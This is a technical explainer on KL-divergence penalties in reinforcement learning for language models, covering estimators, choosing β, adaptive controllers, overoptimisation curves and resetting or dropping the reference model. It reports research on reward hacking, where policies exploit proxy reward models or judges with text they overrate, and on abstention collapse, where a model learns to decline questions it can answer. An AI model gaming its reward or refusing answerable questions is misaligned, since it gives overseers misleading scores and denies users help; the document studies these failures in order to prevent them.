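The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, mainly penalizes the policy for producing text that the reference model almost never produces. The KL in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, mainly penalizes it for rarely producing text that the reference model often produces. Most authors call the usual penalty the "reverse" KL, but Tang and Munos use that name for the opposite direction, so it is safer to check the formula.

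Liu and colleagues compare the two by the number that multiplies the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability. For $k_2$ in the loss, this number is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and for $k_3$ it is $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. They nearly agree when the two models assign similar probabilities, but not elsewhere:

| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | k2 multiplier | k3 multiplier |
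|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly more common than before | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Gibberish that the policy has adopted | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 13.7 | 1.0 |
| Normal word that the policy has nearly dropped | 0.001 | 0.5 | −6.2 | −499 |

The $k_3$ multiplier never exceeds 1, however improbable the token is under the reference model, so GRPO's usual KL term pulls only weakly against gibberish that the policy already writes often. This agrees with the earlier four-output calculation, where the opposite penalty left gibberish with 85% of the probability at β = 1. The term pulls dropped words back strongly on average, but in rare, very large updates, because the policy seldom samples those words.

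### Later tokens and old samples

The two-token example leaves out each token's effect on the rest of the response. A common opening word may lead into a strange continuation, and a penalty in the reward can then discourage the opening word too, because the later deductions count against it. A loss that adds up a separate term for each token misses this effect. Tang and Munos show that such a loss gives only part of the gradient, even if each term is correct. With $k_3$, the loss's gradient doesn't match that of any divergence between whole responses. The formula behind the 85% figure is therefore only a guide to what GRPO does.

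All these results also assume that the responses were sampled from the current policy. PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch, and large training systems generate responses with a copy of the policy that is several updates old. If the responses in the two-token example came from an older policy that chose A and B equally often, the average of $k_1$ would be −0.223 and that of $k_3$ would be 0.339, while the true divergence would still be 0.193.

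The remedy is to weight each sample by PPO's ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. PPO already applies this ratio to the reward, so a penalty included in the reward is weighted automatically. According to Liu and colleagues, implementations that put the penalty in the loss usually leave the ratio out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's gradient is biased when samples come from an older policy.

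### Tests on language models

The most direct comparison is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1, using fresh samples:

- With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at three of the four values of β, and Qwen's at some of them.
- With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of β.
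- With $k_3$ in the loss or $k_1$ in the reward, training was stable.

Of the two stable choices, $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than $k_3$ in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gains were 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the sciences. Putting $k_3$ in both the loss and the reward, which restores the correct gradient, also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

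Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result for the correct gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each estimator in the loss at β = 0.5, and measured average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL term | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

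As the theory predicts, $k_1$ made little difference to the scores, although late in training the model trained with it suddenly drifted further from the reference than the model with no KL term. The policy stayed closer to the reference model with $k_2$ than with $k_3$, and scored slightly lower. Both of these penalties were strong enough to prevent much of the improvement.

These two studies compare estimators at the same β, but the same β can produce different amounts of drift, so differences in scores may partly reflect differences in penalty strength. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against KL divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics, the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward at the same divergence. They suggest that the two directions hardly differ while the policy is close to the reference.

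The choice of gradient mattered much more when the two models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. With $k_3$ in the loss, the divergence barely fell. The correct gradient for each token reduced it, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

The penalty can also stabilize training on old samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using responses from policies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a KL term, but adding either $k_1$ to the reward or $k_3$ to the loss stabilized it, with a β of only 0.005.

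For a new run, $k_1$ in the reward is the safest default, since it has the right gradient on fresh samples and did best in the widest comparison. Developers need to check what their training library calls this setting. In VeRL, for example, Shah and colleagues select $k_1$ in the reward by turning on the option to use KL in the reward and setting the penalty type to "kl". But all the reinforcement-learning runs above rewarded answers that a program could check, so none tested how well the estimators suppress gibberish that a reward model overrates. The case against $k_3$ on that point rests on the mathematics.

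### When the pull towards the reference vanishes

Even a correctly computed KL penalty can stop working when the policy assigns nearly all its probability to one choice. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, studied this in models that learn when to decline a question. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining earned 0. The best strategy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

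Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers, $v$ its log-odds, and $v_0$ the log-odds under the reference model. The gradient of the usual KL divergence with respect to $v$ is

$$p(1-p)(v-v_0)$$

The gradient of the expected reward contains the same factor $p(1-p)$. This factor goes to zero as the policy stops answering, so neither the reward nor the KL penalty changes the policy much. If the reference model answers 90% of the time, the size of the KL penalty's gradient (before multiplying by β) is 0.55 when the policy answers half the time, but only 0.001 when it answers once in 10,000 times.

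The penalty doesn't do much to discourage total abstention either. A policy that never answers has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from this reference model, which at β = 0.05 subtracts 0.115 points per question. If the reference model loses more than 0.115 points on an average question, a policy that never answers gets a higher total than the reference model.

Che and colleagues show that collapse requires questions to share parameters, so that losses on hard questions also lower the probability of answering easy ones. A policy that could adjust its response to each question separately would still learn to answer the ones it knows. During the collapse, the average training reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress.

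They confirmed this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of short factual questions where answering everything loses points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. By the end, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty, the median stayed at 1.000.

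One run with the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, then recovered. The experiments cover only one model family and a simple choice between answering and refusing at the first token, so free-form refusals may behave differently.

In theory, the opposite KL direction would prevent this collapse. Its gradient is $p-p_0$, where $p_0$ is the reference model's probability of answering, so the pull toward answering stays near 0.9 even when the policy has almost stopped answering. But estimating it with $k_3$ in the loss would not help much in practice, because at one answer in 10,000 samples, nearly all of the pull comes from the rare samples with an answer, and most batches would contain none. Computing the divergence exactly over the two options would solve this sampling problem, though this direction would still do little against gibberish.

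Che and colleagues' own remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and it receives one reward for correct answers and another for accurate confidence. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only after deployment. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

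## Choosing how strong the KL penalty should be

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If β is too large, the policy hardly changes and training achieves little, but if it is too small, the policy drifts into text that the reward model overrates. To limit the drift, developers fix β for the whole run, let a controller adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a target, or stop training before quality falls. Experiments that track a gold reward suggest that the result depends mostly on how far the policy ends up from the reference model, and less on which of these methods is used.

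### What a value of β means

The coefficient β sets how many points of reward the policy loses for each nat of divergence, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores had a variance of 1 over the reference model's own outputs. At β = 0.1, each nat therefore lowered the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation. A developer who doubles all the scores has to double β to keep the same balance between reward and penalty.

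The final KL divergence also responds steeply to β. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Three of their runs used the same reward model and the same 1.3-billion-parameter starting model, with different values of β:

| β | Final KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
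| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving β multiplied the divergence by five. A simple case shows why the response is so steep. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that curve by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the formula for the best policy requires, shifts it upwards without changing its shape, and the result is

$$\text{gain in average reward}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

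Halving β doubles the gain but quadruples the KL divergence. Real rewards don't follow a bell curve exactly, and training usually stops short of the best policy, so these formulas can't predict the KL of a particular run. They show, however, that a modest error in β can cause a large error in KL. In the earlier four-output example, which had one badly overrated output, KL rose even faster as β fell.

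### A controller that aims at a target KL

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the divergence and let a controller find β. After each measurement, the controller computes the relative error, clips it, and changes β in proportion. If $D$ is the measured divergence and $D^*$ the target, the rule is

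$$e=\max\!\Big(-0.2,\ \min\!\big(0.2,\ D/D^*-1\big)\Big),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=(1+0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02, so a β of 0.1 becomes 0.102. If the measured divergence were 6.6 nats, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1%.

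Clipping limits the change in β from any single measurement to 2%, which is useful when the KL estimate is noisy. A lasting error still has a large effect, since 35 increases of 2% double β. The text-continuation runs used two million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If the controller updates β once per batch, that is plenty of updates to reach a suitable value.

In theory, setting a KL target is equivalent to fixing β, because any achievable target corresponds to some β whose best policy lies at exactly that KL distance. But the developer rarely knows which β that is.

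A controller also has a drawback that a fixed β lacks, because it weakens the penalty whenever the divergence is below the target. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the divergence is zero and the controller lowers β by 2% at every update until the divergence reaches the target. If quality peaks at 4 nats and the target is 6, the controller will let the policy move past the peak.

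Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. For summarisation they used a fixed β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Developers can also choose β by hand to reach a desired KL, without a controller. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers report that they chose β "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL they considered reasonable. They used 0.02 for most runs, after trying 0.01 and 0.03.

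### Why response length changes what a target means

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The 2019 continuations were 24 tokens long, so a target of 10 nats allowed an average of 0.42 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token answer, the same target would allow only 0.01 nats per token, so the policy could hardly change its style. Some training code logs the average KL per token, which a developer has to multiply by the response length before comparing it with a target for whole responses.

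The right fixed β also depends on response length, because the penalty adds up over every token while the reward model gives only one score per response. With β = 0.05 and a drift of 0.3 nats per token, a 48-token summary loses 0.72 points of reward and a 1,000-token answer loses 15. A β that works for summaries may therefore stop a model that writes long answers from learning anything.

Scaling the target with length solves this problem but weakens the protection against short bursts of nonsense. If the reference model gives a string a probability of $e^{-200}$ and the policy writes it with frequency $p$, the divergence is at least $200p-0.69$ nats, so a target of 6 nats limits $p$ to about 3%. A target of only 0.2 nats per token allows 200 nats over a 1,000-token answer, which would let the policy write that string every time.

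### The gold reward at each distance

To choose a good distance, a developer needs to know how quality changes as the policy moves away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues measured this with the gold reward model described earlier, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policies had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

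They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in all but one set of experiments. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n involves no training, but the selected responses still follow a different distribution from the original ones, and its divergence has an exact formula:

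$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let $u$ be the fraction of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. For ordinary samples, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at level $u$ by that factor. The KL divergence from the original policy is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the selected responses. The average of $\log u$ over those responses is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.2 nats for the best of 8 responses, 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and 10 for the best of 60,000.

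Gao and colleagues then fitted curves for the gold reward $R$, measured from its starting value, against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy model. Broadly, $a$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. The researchers found both curves by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The RL curve can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

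The position of the peak follows from the two formulas:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b$ times the distance at the peak |
| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The RL curve is fairly flat near its peak. A policy at half the ideal KL gets 95% of the maximum gain, and one at twice the ideal gets 92%. The gap widens with larger errors, since a policy at a quarter of the ideal KL still gets 85% but one at four times the ideal gets only 61%. A developer who is unsure of the ideal KL is therefore safer aiming too low than too high.

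In the RL runs, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size while $b$ fell as the proxies grew, so larger proxies gave a higher peak at a larger KL. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL, so policy size hardly mattered for the choice of distance.

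A KL distance that works well for one optimisation method does not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, and more to overoptimise.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to proxies that fail on text unlike their training data. If the proxy's scores were off only by independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for noise. The gold reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall.

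### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. Gold reward followed the same curve against KL divergence in every run, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on that curve. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

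The researchers describe the effect as akin to early stopping, and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. This warning should be taken seriously because PPO's clipping slows the drift from the reference model even when β is zero, so the runs without a penalty were still restrained. The researchers did not know why this restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

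If the result holds, early stopping takes the least compute to find a good distance from the starting model. A single run without a penalty passes through the whole range of distances, whereas comparing five values of β takes five runs. The developer saves checkpoints, has people or a stronger model judge samples from each, and keeps the best one. This works only if the samples are judged often enough to catch the peak in quality, because the proxy reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

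Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of how much a developer can lose by not stopping training early. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, using a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tried six values of β from 0 to 0.2 and chose the one with the best win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a gold reward model. Even with this tuned penalty, the win rate reached 55.8% during training and then fell to 21.0% by the end. They used the same gold model to pick the best checkpoint and to make the comparison, which slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping but can't account for a gap of 35 points.

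Stronger penalties in the same experiment kept the policy closer to the reference model but also limited how much it could improve. Ono and colleagues argue that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Their method gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would move its score across the group's average. The run with this method ended at 60.0%, better than the penalised run at its best.

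Developers can also start with a strong penalty and relax it during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divided training into stages and used β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third, and so on. This clearly beat a fixed β, but it did not work as well as moving the reference model, which the next section covers.

### What human judges found

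A gold reward model only approximates human judgement, so it matters whether human ratings show the same rise and fall. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies with a range of KL penalties against an early version of their reward model, then asking labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences were anti-correlated with its predictions. One policy reached a KL of about 250 nats, or at least 5 nats per token.

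"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used a KL coefficient of β = 0.05 for its main runs, which gave a KL divergence of 18 nats for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 14 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports human ratings for different values of the KL coefficient β. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty helped even though the training also included a likelihood term (discussed in a later section).

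This result is compatible with that of Gao and colleagues, who found no benefit from a penalty in the same setting, because the two studies made different comparisons. InstructGPT compared values of β, and a policy trained without a penalty may have passed its peak by the time people rated it. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence. A penalty can help by stopping a run at a good divergence without making the policy at that divergence any better.

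### Tests from 2026

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen3-14B to predict its 0-to-9 scores without writing reasoning first, then used this smaller judge to train Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. The smaller judge agreed well with the gold judge on ordinary responses, scoring 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

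One study tested KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight, and the policies came to score well with the judge used in training and badly with the gold judge. Larger judges did generally help in the study's other runs without a penalty, where they delayed reward hacking and raised the peak score from the gold judge.

The result rules out a useful effect only for the weights tested, which may have been weak for GRPO. GRPO rescales the reward, which weakens the penalty when the judge's scores barely differ, and its usual $k_3$ term only weakly discourages text that the policy has already adopted. A larger weight might have held the policy back before its peak, but with slower learning.

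In another 2026 study, the same value of 0.1 was far too strong. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a model to write stories with online Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In this method the policy writes two responses, a judge picks the better one, and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_{\text{better}}-\ell_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

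where each $\ell$ is the log-ratio of a whole response. DPO has no separate KL term, but β plays a similar role. With a large β, a small difference in log-ratios is enough to make the loss small, so the policy has little reason to move further.

Of the five values of the KL coefficient β tested, from 0.1 down to 0.002, the smallest gave the best stories according to a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. The peak rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, a gap that means winning about 99% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Lowering β did not always help, as 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

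These runs lasted only about 260 steps, and longer training might have taken the policies with a small β past their peak. The gold judge came from the same model family as the judge used in training and may have missed the same flaws. In a related run at β = 0.02, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the rating peaked, so a high rating did not mean the writing was varied.

There is little clear evidence from 2025 and 2026 that a tuned KL penalty improves the gold reward. The best comes from a sweep by Ono and colleagues that included β = 0. Some penalty worked better than none for both models, with tuned values of 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the Pythia run still lost most of its gains by the end. With verifiable rewards, a penalty can do harm. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

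### Setting β in practice

The best values of β in these studies range from 0.002 to 0.1, so a developer can't safely copy one from another project. A better approach is to run a few short trials with values about a factor of three apart and record the KL divergence per response in each. People or a stronger model then judge samples from checkpoints with different KL divergences. Plotting these judgements against KL divergence, rather than β or training steps, makes the trials comparable and shows where quality peaks.

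Once the developer knows roughly where the peak lies, any of the three methods can keep the policy near it:

| Method | What the developer sets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | The price of each nat | A new seed, reward scale or response length changes the final distance |
| Controller | The target KL | The policy drifts out to the target even if quality peaks earlier |
| Early stopping | The checkpoint to keep | Infrequent judging misses the peak |

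The methods also work well together. A moderate fixed β slows the drift, leaving more time to notice a fall in quality, and saved checkpoints let the developer go back to an earlier policy. A developer who relies on β alone and evaluates only the last checkpoint could end up with a policy like the Pythia one, whose win rate had fallen by more than half.

If quality peaks very early, a different β will not help much, and it is better to work on the reward model. The developer can make it larger, give it more data, or retrain it during the run on the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to estimate the benefit of retraining. If $k$ successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gold reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where a single reward model would peak, using two would increase the gain by 69%. This estimate is calculated,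 not measured, and it assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add up.

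## Choosing the reference model, resetting it, or dropping it

A developer using a KL penalty has to choose both its strength and the reference model from which to measure drift. Some developers periodically replace the original reference with a newer copy of the policy, and many who train on checkable answers use no reference. Resetting or dropping the reference gives the policy more room to learn, but also lets its language change more.

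### Which model to use as the anchor

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. SFT then trains the base model to imitate example answers. In RLHF the reference is usually this fine-tuned model, which, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, already writes fluently, follows instructions and gives most of its probability to reasonable responses.

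A base model is a worse reference for a policy that has to answer questions. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, started from three small base models that, after solving a mathematics problem, kept writing and solving new ones until they reached the length limit. If such a reference model ends its text after the answer only one time in a hundred, a policy that always stops there has 4.6 nats of divergence from that decision alone. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points per response, even though the developer wants the policy to stop.

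The best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's odds between responses with equal reward, so the penalty also preserves faults that the reward does not cover. If the reference model often pads its answers and padding does not affect the reward, the best policy will often pad its answers too.

The reference does not have to be a trained model. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, raised the starting model's response probabilities to a power α and used the rescaled result as the reference. An α above 1 shifts probability from less likely responses to more likely ones. In the earlier four-output example with β = 0.4, setting α = 2 would cut the gibberish output's share from 90.3% to 0.003% and raise the good answer's from 8.3% to 75%.

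Training worked less well than this calculation suggests. When Mittal and colleagues gave the altered reference more weight relative to the reward, their 3-billion-parameter models did worse on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and training became less stable. One likely cause is that sharpening favours the most probable responses, which tend to be short.

Developers can also apply the penalty to prompts other than the ones they are training on. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains a model so that its verdict on a whole set of rules agrees with its verdicts on the individual rules. It turns off the usual KL penalty, which would have held the model to its old verdicts on whole sets, and instead penalises divergence from the base model on single-rule prompts, using responses the base model had written beforehand.

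### Resetting the policy or the reference

An early form of resetting moved the policy and left the reference alone. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, used this procedure:

1. Keep a slow copy of the policy. After each update, move its weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy's weights.
2. At regular intervals, overwrite the policy with the slow copy.
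3. Set the slow copy back to the initial model and continue training.

Each reset moves the policy partway back to its initial weights. If the slow copy keeps 99% of its old weights at every update and the resets come 100 updates apart, the initial weights still make up 37% of the copy at each reset. Noukhovitch and colleagues reported higher reward with less drift than other methods on a small translation task and a film-review sentiment task. The method also improved a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B.

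More recent work does the reverse and moves the reference to the policy. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a very small KL weight of β = 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's state, which includes running averages of past gradients. This left the policy unchanged but reset its KL divergence from the reference to zero.

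The NVIDIA researchers reset the reference model because the KL term can come to dominate the loss as the policy moves away from the reference, until updates achieve little. They trained in eight consecutive runs. The first ended with unstable training and falling validation scores, and extending it caused a sharp drop on programming problems. After a reset, the model continued to improve in the second run with the same settings. The third run went well until responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The researchers dealt with this by penalising responses that did not end properly. They later doubled the number of responses per prompt, with two more resets, and finished with a longer context window.

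By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because the starting model often formatted its answers wrongly and lost marks even on simple arithmetic. The researchers also changed the data, the reward and the sampling between runs, so these gains can't be attributed to the resets alone. Even the recovery after the first run could be due to the new reference, the fresh optimiser or both. Because the KL penalty was weak (β = 0.0001), the optimiser may have mattered more, although a penalty of this strength did slow the loss of entropy in a separate test.

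*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) teaches a model to reason in a new language by requiring more of that language in stages. In the late stages, when almost all the reasoning has to be in the new language, it resets the reference model and applies a KL penalty. Removing both substantially reduced performance, but the paper leaves a similar gap because it did not remove them one at a time.

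*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides a cleaner test, with a learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference after a fixed number of steps and kept training after the reward had levelled off. For summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate on the gold reward was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets helped three of the four models on this task and made almost no difference to the fourth. On a set of general instructions, however, they beat the fixed penalty for only one of three model sizes, by half a point. According to the researchers, resets help by steering training towards policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly.

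The reference model can also change gradually. *GTR-Turbo* (2025), a method for training agents that work with images and text, merges the weights of all checkpoints so far into a new reference before each round of training. The initial model is one of those checkpoints, so it still influences the reference, but less with each round.

### Total drift after several resets

A penalty with a moving reference limits how far the policy goes between resets, but it no longer limits the total distance from the original model. If each stage of training reaches its best policy and the next stage uses that policy as its reference, the exponential factors multiply:

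$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad \pi_i\propto\pi_0\,e^{ir/\beta}$$

Ackermann and colleagues note that the best policy after $i$ stages is the one a single stage would reach with a penalty of β/i. In the four-output example, with β held at 1, gibberish's share rises from 0.08% after the first stage to 29.8% after the second and 99.5% after the third.

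The KL divergence from the original model grows faster than the number of stages, and it grows with the square of that number when rewards follow a bell curve, as in the earlier formula. In that case, ten stages that each move the policy 1 nat from its latest reference leave it 100 nats from the original model. The divergence in the training log would never exceed 1 nat, because it returns to zero at every reset. A developer who resets the reference should keep the original model and occasionally measure the policy's divergence from it.

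These formulas describe the best policies, which real training doesn't fully reach. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs, lowering β worked less well than resetting the reference model.

### Why clipping does not replace an anchor

The clipping in PPO and GRPO limits only each update, so it is not a substitute for a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO without a KL term, starts every training step by copying the current policy into the "old" policy. It then clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token's probability has risen from 1% to 1.28%, raising it further brings no gain in that step, but the next step starts from 1.28%. If every step pushed a token to the limit, its probability could go from one in a million to more than a half in 54 steps.

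A KL penalty towards the policy that generated the batch has the same weakness, although it can prevent other failures. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes GRPO experiments on models trained from scratch, which had no earlier model to use as a reference. Training was stable with a penalty of β = 0.04 towards the sampling policy. Without it, training collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and errors became more frequent as training went on.

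Large training systems have a further mismatch, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open model from China, describes a filter that ignores a token if the two programs' probabilities for it differ by more than a factor of two. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert sees a general move towards such controls in 2026, particularly for agents that take twenty or more turns. His example is TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, where a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the final recipe omits it.

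### Why many recipes drop the penalty

One reason to drop the reference model is to save memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. The copy needs no training, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that it still has to process every token of every response. Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025), calls the extra computation unjustified because the policy moves far from the reference anyway.

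Developers of reasoning models often want the policy to move that far, because a model that learns to work through a problem over thousands of tokens has to write very differently from the model it started as. *DAPO* gives this reason for leaving out the KL term, and *GLM-5* reports removing it from reasoning training to speed up improvement. According to Ackermann and colleagues, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, also omitted it. Lambert lists the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among those with no KL penalty or reference model, though Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as keeping the penalty for stability.

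Dropping the penalty is also safer when a program checks the answers, because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared the two kinds of reward on an arithmetic puzzle. Performance kept improving with a correct checker and no KL penalty. With a reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy found responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. A strong KL penalty blocked learning, and a weak one still let performance fall. The paper instead limited the policy to the reference model's most probable tokens at each position.

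Ackermann and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. With a rule-based checker, accuracy was 72.9% without a KL penalty and 72.4% with one. With a small language model as the judge, accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. So the success of penalty-free training on checkable problems does not justify dropping the penalty when a model assigns the reward.

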